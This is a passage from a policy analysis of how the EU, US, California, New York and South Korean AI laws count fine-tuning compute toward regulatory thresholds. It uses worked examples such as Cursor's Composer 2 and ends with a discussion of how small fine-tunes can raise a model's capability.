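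The European Commission explains in its 2026 FAQ that later versions count as the same model because developers change their models constantly and it is hard to say which changes are big enough to make a new one. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027, and the Commission notes that this grace period can therefore cover a version released today under a new name.

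An outside fine-tuner does not get the base-model provider's extra time to comply. If it uses more than one third of the compute used to train a 2024 base model, it is placing a new model on the market and has duties immediately, while the base-model provider has until August 2027. The delay also weakens the case for exempting smaller modifications, which assumes that the base-model provider has already assessed the risks. For example, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, so the Act does not require Meta to have assessed that model's risks until August 2027.

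### When the base model's compute is unknown

The one-third test requires a figure for the base model's training compute, which some developers do not publish. If the fine-tuner cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a base model in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for any other general-purpose model.

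The fallback treats the base model as the smallest one that would normally belong to its class. A fine-tuner who has passed one third of the base model's compute will therefore almost never escape the test because that compute is unknown. However, a fine-tuner of a model well above the minimum can meet the test without having passed one third of its actual compute.

Suppose the base model is in the systemic-risk class and its provider used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. A fine-tuner who knew this figure could use up to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider. Without that figure, the fine-tuner would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth as much. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the two limits are equivalent to $11.7 million and $2.3 million of compute.

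The drop is much steeper for ordinary models, because that class covers a hundredfold range of compute. With a base of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit falls from 1.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, a factor of 50. If the model has 70 billion parameters, the fine-tuner can train it on about 4 trillion tokens under the higher limit and 79 billion under the lower one. A run that triggers the duties costs over a million dollars under the higher limit but about $23,000 under the lower one, which a small company or a university group could afford.

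Fine-tuners of open-weight models can often avoid the fallback. They can count the parameters in the downloaded weights and, if the provider has published the number of training tokens, use 6PD to estimate the base model's training compute. If the provider keeps that number secret, they can't make this estimate and also have trouble telling which fallback applies. If the base model is around 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has not announced its class, the limit could be either 3.3 × 10^22 or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

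### How much error the test allows

Even a published figure is an estimate, and the 30% error that the European Commission permits applies to both halves of the ratio. Take a fine-tuner who reports 3 × 10^24 FLOP of new training on a base model reported at 9 × 10^24, a ratio of exactly one third. The true value of m could lie between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^24, and the true value of B between 6.3 and 11.7 × 10^24. At the extremes, the true ratio is

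- 2.1 / 11.7 ≈ 0.18, if the fine-tuner overestimated its own compute and the base-model provider underestimated;
- 3.9 / 6.3 ≈ 0.62, if the errors went the other way.

If the reported ratio is between 0.18 and 0.62, the true ratio could therefore be above or below one third. The estimates in this example also leave the base model's class uncertain, because the range for B includes 10^25. The draft was stricter about precision and accepted approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%. If both figures were that accurate, the uncertain range would be only 0.30 to 0.37.

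The extremes occur only if the two compute figures have large errors in opposite directions. A fine-tuner who trains every parameter and knows how many tokens the base model was trained on can make this unlikely by comparing token counts. The number of parameters cancels out, along with any error in it, and developers usually know their token counts well. The uncertainty is greater when the fine-tuner calculates its own compute from chip usage and takes the base model's from an outside estimate. The guidelines allow either method for either figure and do not require the same method for both.

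### Composer 2 and other real modifications

Most known fine-tunes are far from this zone of uncertainty, but practice has been moving toward it. Post-training took a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's total compute budget. If an outside fine-tuner had done that work, it would have used 25% of the base compute, which is below one third but close enough for the permitted errors to matter.

By March 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, had far exceeded the one-third threshold with a model called Composer 2. Cursor did not at first say where the model came from, but users soon traced it to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and both companies have confirmed this. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the base, Kimi K2.5, as a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.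 Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large body of data, mostly code, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, updating all the parameters. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026) quotes a post by Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, saying that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and the rest came from Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports the base's share as a quarter of the pretraining. In that case, Cursor's share of the total would be even larger, because its reinforcement learning would be additional.

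Robinson gave a rounded share and no figure in FLOP, but the one-third test depends only on a ratio. If a quarter of the compute came from the base, Cursor added three times as much as Moonshot had used, or 300% against a threshold of 33%. With 30% errors in both estimates, the true ratio would still be between about 160% and 560%. The narrower definition of training compute, which might exclude the generation of answers in reinforcement learning, would change the result only if it removed eight-ninths of Cursor's compute and none of Moonshot's. Cursor must have had some estimate of the base model's compute to state a share at all, so it doesn't need the fallback.

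By this measure, Cursor is the provider of Composer 2 wherever it offers the model in the EU. This applies even though customers use the model through Cursor's product, because the Commission treats a model built into an application as being on the market. Cursor would have difficulty arguing that Composer 2 is too specialized in coding to be a general-purpose model, because it derives from a model with broad abilities. The AI Office draft offered some support for that argument, with an example of a model trained only on code that might fall outside the definition, but the July guidelines omit the example and count code as text.

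Composer 2 may well be in the systemic-risk class too. A quarter of its total compute came from Moonshot's base model, so it passes 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10^24. A model with 32 billion active parameters reaches that amount after training on about 13 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Cursor would then have to carry out a systemic-risk assessment even if Moonshot's own model was below the threshold.

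The model's performance suggests that this would be a reasonable outcome, at least for coding. The Decoder reported that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9. Cursor had reached the level of the leading laboratories by fine-tuning another company's open weights. Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, came out in May 2026 and used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, which would mean that the modification used more than five times as much compute as the base model.

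The Commission had called its criterion "primarily forward-looking", and within eight months a commercial product, Cursor's Composer 2, exceeded it ninefold. The relative test works well for derivatives like this one, because Cursor did most of the training, had the money to do it and knows far more than Moonshot does about what the model learned. The case is not evidence that the test works for small, dangerous modifications.

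### The rule in force

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* are dated 18 July 2025. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. A court could decide that a fine-tuner who used 20% of the base model's compute had changed the model significantly, or that one who used 40% had not. The guidelines still matter in practice because the Commission alone enforces providers' obligations and has announced that it will follow its own interpretation. Its 2026 FAQ keeps both the one-third test and the fallback, and repeats that the approach may change as fine-tuners use more compute.

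The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), although a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus had postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027. The office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) noted that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

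The AI Office will probably talk to a fine-tuner near the one-third threshold before taking formal action. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office planned to hold technical discussions with companies, which it expected to intensify after August 2026, and to use its formal powers only if those discussions failed. This approach suits a test with so much room for error, because a fine-tuner whose reported compute is 30% of the original model's can show its calculations before the Office considers a fine.

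The European Commission must adjust the 10^25 FLOP threshold when technological change requires it, and can do so without a new law, but by April 2026 it had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold would not change the one-third test where the base model's compute is known. A fine-tuner of Llama 3.1 405B would still become a provider at 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold rose to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues advised, that fine-tuner would usually have only the ordinary duties, because the model's total compute would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

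For base models with undisclosed compute, the same increase would tighten the test for some fine-tuners, even though it is meant to relieve developers. A base model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would normally leave the systemic-risk class, so its fine-tuners would move from the higher fallback to the lower one. Their limit would fall from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and they would become providers after a hundredth of the computing. The Commission could prevent this by revising the fallback at the same time, or by requiring base-model providers to publish their models' training compute.

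## How American and South Korean laws count fine-tuning compute

American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure for systemic risk, and South Korea has adopted the same threshold. American lawmakers have agreed much less on how to count fine-tuning compute. A 2023 federal order left the question open, a 2024 California bill used a two-tier test, and a 2025 export rule mixed cumulative and relative counting. The state laws that followed define training compute in a sentence that lawyers can read in two opposite ways.

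To compare the texts, suppose a company releases an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a small firm fine-tunes it with 10^21 FLOP and sells access to the result. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the original training would cost about $140 million and the fine-tuning about $700.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies developing the most capable models to report on their training and safety tests to the federal government. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, section 4.2 applied this duty to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The section had no rule for fine-tuning and did not specify whether a single company had to do all the training. The small firm's model is above the threshold if the base model's compute counts. Otherwise, it is below the threshold by a factor of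 100,000.

The order also had a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. It didn't specify a counting method, and for these models cumulative counting, normally the stricter method, could exempt a model that incremental counting would cover. Suppose a laboratory used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on genetic sequences. Under incremental counting, the laboratory would have to report the run because it is above 10^23 FLOP and entirely biological. Under cumulative counting, the total is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but only 0.5% of that training was biological, so the lower threshold wouldn't apply and the total would fall below the higher one.

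President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent reporting rule.

### SB 1047 and "covered model derivatives"

California's legislature passed a much more explicit rule in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer could produce a "covered model" in two ways:

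- by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million;
- by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost above $10 million.

Either route brought the full duties, including a written safety protocol before training began and a yearly outside audit. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $21 million, so a fine-tuner would have met the cost condition well before the compute condition. If the price of computing had fallen by more than half, the fine-tuner would have met the compute condition first. For new models, the cost condition was harder to meet at Heim and Koessler's prices, because 10^26 operations cost $70 million and a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to reach $100 million.

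The bill put lesser modifications in a separate class, "covered model derivatives". This class included unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies below the second tier. The bill required the base-model provider to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause or enable critical harms such as mass casualties, and to consider in its testing what others might do to the model after release. These requirements were one source of the political fight over the bill's effect on open models.

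In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a provider could guarantee so much. By its account, responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only at 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute used to train the smallest covered model. The committee compared this threshold with leaked figures that put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens, and with OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A fine-tuner could therefore have trained a model like GPT-4 on almost 4 trillion tokens, about 20 million times OpenAI's figure, while the provider remained responsible for the result.

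That comparison is a little unfair, since a change in tone or format after 100 examples is very different from a new ability to cause mass casualties. The committee was still right that nobody had evidence for setting the threshold at 3 × 10^25. Its remedy was to let a state body revise both compute thresholds from 2027. The final bill gave that power to the Government Operations Agency, but allowed the dollar amounts to change only with inflation.

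The dollar amounts also seem to have introduced a drafting mistake. In the June version, every fine-tuned copy that used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative. The final version added the $10 million condition to this definition as well as to the second tier. Under a literal reading, the small firm's $700 fine-tune would have been neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, and the base-model provider's duties would not have extended to it. At Heim and Koessler's prices, only fine-tunes between about 1.4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations would have met the definition.

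Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this. The same bill required providers to assess the risks of later modifications, which it defined to include removing safeguards, and that costs far less than $10 million. They probably meant the new condition to keep small fine-tuners from counting as developers, then mistakenly repeated it where it didn't belong. A court might have partly fixed the problem by treating a fine-tuned model inside an application as a copy "combined with other software".

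### The export rule for model weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The count was cumulative across training stages. It included fine-tuning but not the collection and curation of data, according to *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Published open-weight models were exempt because American export law does not cover published technology.

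Under the US AI diffusion rule, if a company trained an open model further and kept the new weights closed, the derivative needed a licence only if the added training was large. Two law firms describe the limit differently. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) puts it at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the same fixed number but measures the 25% against the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

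If "the total" means all the training behind the derivative, Perkins Coie's percentage is equivalent to the one-third test that the European Commission chose six months later, except that it comes with a fixed minimum. Under that reading, the limit for the invented base model is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If that model is also the most advanced open one, ArentFox Schiff's version sets the limit at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that spent $42 million to add 6 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore need a licence under ArentFox Schiff's description but not under Perkins Coie's. The small firm is far below both limits.

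The rule was stricter about models that were already controlled. ArentFox Schiff notes that fine-tuning a controlled foreign-made model did not change its status. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, also limited operators of approved data centres to 25% of "the training operations of the original AI model" when they fine-tuned controlled models outside a list of favoured countries or for companies based outside those countries.

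This difference makes sense for an export control, which is meant to keep a capability from reaching certain buyers. Anyone abroad can already download an open base model, so an exporter who sells a closed derivative supplies only what the fine-tuning added. For the same reason, the rule exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced open one, so each stronger open release could raise the threshold for everyone. There is less reason to ignore the open model's compute in a safety law, because such a law addresses what the finished model can do, and a modification that takes little compute may make an available model more dangerous.

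Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but they never had to because the new administration abandoned it that week. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes the replacement guidance, including a policy statement dated 13 May on chips used to train AI models.

### SB 53 and another company's training run

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, mainly a transparency law, which Newsom signed on 29 September and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That count must include "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

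The duties apply to frontier developers. A frontier developer is someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" on it as the definition of a frontier model requires.

The small firm is a frontier developer under what can be called the inherited-compute reading. The definition of a frontier model includes the original training run and doesn't require the fine-tuner to have done it, and a "preceding foundation model" could be anyone's. The condition about the person's computing power refers back to this definition, so the firm can count as having used all the compute the definition includes, just over 2 × 10^26.

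The own-compute reading is based on the words "the person has used". The small firm used 10^21 operations and the other company used the rest, so on this reading the firm is not a frontier developer, even if its product is a frontier model. The sentence about original runs and later modifications is then read as preventing a developer from splitting its own training into stages and counting each separately.

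The own-compute reading is better, mainly because the alternative makes the second condition redundant. If the original run's compute counts toward the total of everyone who fine-tunes a frontier model, then everyone who has trained one has automatically used enough compute, and the legislature had no reason to add a separate requirement. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant.

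The legislative record also supports this reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing two weeks before the signing, describes a frontier developer as someone who "has access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold", which a firm with $700 to spend does not have. In its findings, the legislature mentions the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier and leaves the risks from their models to future legislation. A later section of the Act provides for advice on keeping the definition aimed at "developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier". That phrase would be strange if developing a frontier model by any means were enough to qualify.

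Some ambiguity remains, because the committee's phrase is a paraphrase and "access to" compute is looser than "used". A cautious lawyer could advise a fine-tuner to act as though the original training run counts.

### What the small firm would owe

Under the own-compute reading, the small firm has none of SB 53's duties for frontier developers. Under the inherited-compute reading, it has four:

- It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the firm's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.
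- It must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.
- It must respect the Act's protections for employees who report serious dangers.

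The report takes little work. Most fine-tuners who publish a model already write a model card, which is a page describing the model, and the Act accepts the card as the report if it has the right information. The firm may not even need the report. If it has only adapted the model to insurance claims, it can argue that the model is neither a new frontier model nor a substantially modified one. It could also argue that it has no frontier model at all, because such a specialised model no longer meets the definition of a foundation model, which must be designed for general output.

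Neither reading requires the firm to test whether fine-tuning has made the model more dangerous. If the small firm had trained the model to plan work with pathogens, it would have to describe the model's intended uses and report a catastrophe afterwards under the inherited-compute reading. These duties are a weak safeguard against risky modifications that take little compute, which are the best reason for counting the base model's compute.

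At larger scales, the own-compute reading has a gap that can leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 4 × 10^25, which would cost $28 million. If the original run counts toward the model's total, the result is a frontier model, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. But neither company has used 10^26 FLOP itself, so neither is a frontier developer. A chain of fine-tuners could take a model well past the threshold in the same way. SB 1047's second tier had the same gap.

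### The $500 million revenue line

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large frontier developers. These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and any outside evaluators' part in them, in its transparency reports;
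- send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months;
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

According to the 2025 committee analysis, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The small firm would not face these fines even under the inherited-compute reading, because it would not be a large frontier developer.

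The choice between the readings therefore has little effect on small firms but could be burdensome for big companies that do little AI development. A supermarket group with $2 billion in revenue that makes the same $700 fine-tune for its suppliers would have no frontier duties under the own-compute reading, but would be a large frontier developer under the inherited-compute reading. It would then have to publish a framework covering the risks of models giving expert-level help with weapons and evading human control, and could be fined if it did not write one. If it kept the model in-house, it would not need the transparency report but would still need the framework and the summaries of internal risks. Affiliates' revenue counts as well, so a start-up with no sales could cross the revenue threshold if a large company controls it.

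California's Joint Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, warned about such revenue thresholds. The committee analysis quotes the group's concern that thresholds based on company size could bring in established companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. The group also worried that small developers can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The trade associations CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association used this second argument against the bill. Their argument was reasonable for the heavier duties, but they overlooked the lighter ones, which apply regardless of a developer's revenue.

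### Versions "substantially modified" by others

SB 53 does not define a substantially modified version. It requires each large frontier developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to require a new transparency report. Smaller developers have no framework, and the Act sets no percentage threshold for them like Europe's one third.

The same three associations also asked the legislature to exempt frontier developers from responsibility for versions of their models that outsiders had "substantially modified". In their letter, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that without an exemption, nobody would be sure who was accountable. The legislature passed the bill without the exemption.

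For transparency reports, the associations' concern seems exaggerated. The duty to report arises when a frontier developer deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party. A base-model provider does not deploy a version that someone else has modified and released. But the Act's definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification, so the provider's own risk assessment could have to treat what others are likely to do with the weights as a foreseeable risk of releasing them.

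Incident reports are the hardest case. A frontier developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models". If the small firm's version helps someone cause mass casualties, the base-model provider can argue that the model is no longer its own. Under the own-compute reading, the small firm has no duty to report either. A member of the public may report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Act would not clearly require anyone to. The exemption the associations wanted would have settled the provider's position without making anyone else responsible for reporting. A better clarification would have assigned that duty to someone else.

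California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on updating the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether people can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The own-compute rule does better on the first two criteria, because a fine-tuner needs only its own records. Neither rule is easy for outsiders to check, although they could look up a base model's published compute. The department can only advise, so any change to SB 53's wording would need a new law.

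### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law was originally quite different from California's but ended up close to it. The state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original version applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. It also covered models made by distillation if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra.

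The distillation clause in effect added a lower tier, set in dollars, that did not apply to ordinary fine-tuning. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so a developer could have come under the Act with 7% of the compute in the main threshold.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState reports that the final version follows California's law on which models it covers. The law firm Davis Polk confirms that the threshold is 10^26 and that, as in California, compute from both original training runs and later training or fine-tuning of a preceding foundation model counts towards it.

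New York's law is therefore as unclear as California's about whose original training run counts. The arguments for the own-compute reading apply in New York to the extent that they rest on the shared wording, but a New York court would not have to give much weight to a California committee's explanation.

The amendment also changed which developers have the heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that it replaced a test based on compute with California's $500 million revenue threshold. According to JD Supra, the earlier test applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. That test arguably handled fine-tuners better, because a supermarket group that spent $700 on fine-tuning would not have met it, whatever its sales, unless the law also attributed the base model's costs to the group.

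The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster. Davis Polk notes that only large frontier developers face civil enforcement and the most onerous duties. The small firm would have the lighter duties at most, and only if the original run's compute counted toward its total.

### Federal action in 2025 and 2026

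The main federal threat to these state rules is pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Such an order cannot repeal a state statute. After the March amendment, Pozza, Scott and White described New York's law as in tension with the administration's efforts to replace the patchwork of state laws with federal legislation.

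The White House has also prepared a voluntary review of models' cyber capabilities before release. Tech Brew reports that the review covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models, and suggests that one reason is that anyone can download open weights and remove the safeguards. As with the 2025 export rule, the difficult case is a company that builds on open weights and keeps the resulting model closed. The reported terms include neither a method for counting that model's compute nor a definition of "state of the art".

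A federal definition would matter in California even without pre-emption. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53, it must follow definitions in federal law or regulation as far as they are consistent with the Act's purposes. If Congress chose incremental counting, California would have a reason to resolve the ambiguity the same way.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by presidential decree. An AI business operator responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

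The wording of Article 32 favours cumulative counting more clearly than SB 53's does. It applies the compute threshold to the system and does not require the operator itself to have used that much compute. Training the small firm's system took just over 2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, so on an ordinary reading the system meets the threshold. Article 32 also has no revenue threshold that reduces duties for small companies. The Act's definition of an AI business operator includes companies that offer products built on other people's AI as well as those that develop AI, so the firm could not avoid the duties simply by saying that it had not built the base model.

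The decree requires a system to meet criteria set by the ministry as well as the compute threshold. These criteria take account of how advanced the technology is and how serious the risks are. They could exempt the insurance model while still covering one that plans work with pathogens, a distinction that no count of B and m can make. Their value depends on how the ministry applies them to derivatives, which a small firm would have trouble predicting from its compute figures alone.

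The penalties are low. If an operator fails to comply with Article 32, the government first orders it to correct the problem, and can fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it ignores the order. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. South Korea's law has the broadest wording of the laws in force discussed here, but it poses less risk to a small fine-tuner than the wording suggests.

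### The rules compared

The last column applies each text to the small firm, which adds 10^21 FLOP to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26.

| Jurisdiction and text | Counting method | Threshold | Duty on the small fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Unspecified | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the government if the base compute counted, otherwise none |
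| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Two-tier | 10^26 and $100 million; 3 × 10^25 and $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model | None as a developer |
| United States, export rule (rescinded) | Cumulative, with a separate limit on training added to open weights | 10^26; for closed derivatives of open models, more than 2.5 × 10^25 or 25%, whichever is higher | None |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Cumulative for one developer's stages; disputed across developers | 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Probably none; otherwise a short report, incident reporting and the other basic duties |
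| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Probably none; otherwise the lighter duties |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force) | Cumulative on its ordinary meaning | 10^26, plus the ministry's criteria | Risk management and reporting to the ministry if the system meets all the criteria |

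## The case for counting base-model compute

The argument for adding a base model's compute to a fine-tuner's total has three premises:

1. Compute thresholds exist to find highly capable models.
2. A derivative gets most of its capability from its base model.
3. A law should treat equally capable models alike, however their developers built them.

If all three are true, a threshold that ignores the base model's compute will miss models that legislators wanted to find. A separate argument is that even a tiny modification can change a model's risk. The modified model can behave in ways that nobody tested for when they assessed the base model, so somebody should have to examine it.

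These two arguments are in tension. A derivative that inherits more from its base model needs less new assessment, but the base model's compute predicts the result less well if a small training run can change a lot. The arguments are compatible only if capability comes mostly from the base model while behaviour can be changed with little compute, which is roughly what the experiments have found.

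### What the thresholds are meant to find

Heim and Koessler describe training compute as a way to identify general-purpose models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. By that standard, regulators have the least reason to exclude pretraining, because it set the parameter values that a short fine-tuning run changes only slightly.

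Thresholds are meant to identify developers with money as well as capable models, and the two purposes conflict for fine-tuned open models. Legislators should count the base model's compute if they mainly want to find capable models, but not if they mainly want to place duties on companies that can afford them. The first premise is therefore true but incomplete, and much of the disagreement about counting comes from the purpose it omits.

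Inherited compute also becomes outdated as a measure, because every future derivative of Llama 3.1 405B will start from the same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, however far that model has fallen behind newer ones. An old model trained from scratch has the same problem, so this is mainly an argument for raising the threshold regularly.

### Where a derivative's capability comes from

The inheritance premise looks doubtful at first, because fine-tuning can improve a model a great deal. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain:

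gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that an unmodified model would need to match the modified one's score. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain (C′/C) was more than 20.

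| Modification | Fine-tuning compute as a share of the original training | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | About 0.1% | Above 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions |
| Answering questions with a web browser (WebGPT) | About 0.01% | Above 13 on a question-answering test |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | About 0.05% | Above 26 on a mathematics test, with 200 times the inference compute |
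| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 10% | About 5 on science tests, above 67 on mathematics tests |
| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | About 0.31% | Above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests |

The last row shows how to read the others. InstructGPT became much better at following users' requests but no better at many other things, whereas more pretraining improves a model at almost everything. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single figure, though they trusted the overall pattern. They also noted that many techniques work only on models that are already large enough, which is consistent with the inheritance premise.

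A later experiment, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used even less compute. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers also made it reason for longer. The competition had only 30 problems, so the gain from training was seven more correct answers. But the score on a separate set of 500 problems also rose, from 84.0% to 92.6%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

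If the processors had run at their full speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s throughout, the run would have taken

16 × (26 × 60) × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

The fine-tuning compute costs less than $20 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Even if Alibaba had pretrained the model on only a trillion tokens, a small fraction of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the fine-tune would have added about 0.013% to the base model's compute. With as many tokens as Meta used, it would have added less than 0.001%. These figures leave out the compute that Google's Gemini model used to write reasoning for the original pool of 59,000 questions, which could raise them many times over.

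*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) revisits the result and concludes that the ability to reason was already in the pretrained weights. On this account, the 1,000 examples taught the model to write out reasoning it could already do, and no amount of later training can draw out an ability that pretraining never provided. The last claim is too strong as a general rule, since a long enough fine-tune is hard to tell apart from more pretraining. But the explanation is convincing for a 26-minute run, because a thousand examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics, even when a stronger model wrote them.

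The experiment also shows that modification compute is a poor measure of a modification's effect. Muennighoff and colleagues also chose 1,000 examples from the same pool by other methods, such as random selection or longest reasoning. Models trained on these sets scored about 30% worse on the competition problems on average, despite using similar or greater compute. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the best 1,000.

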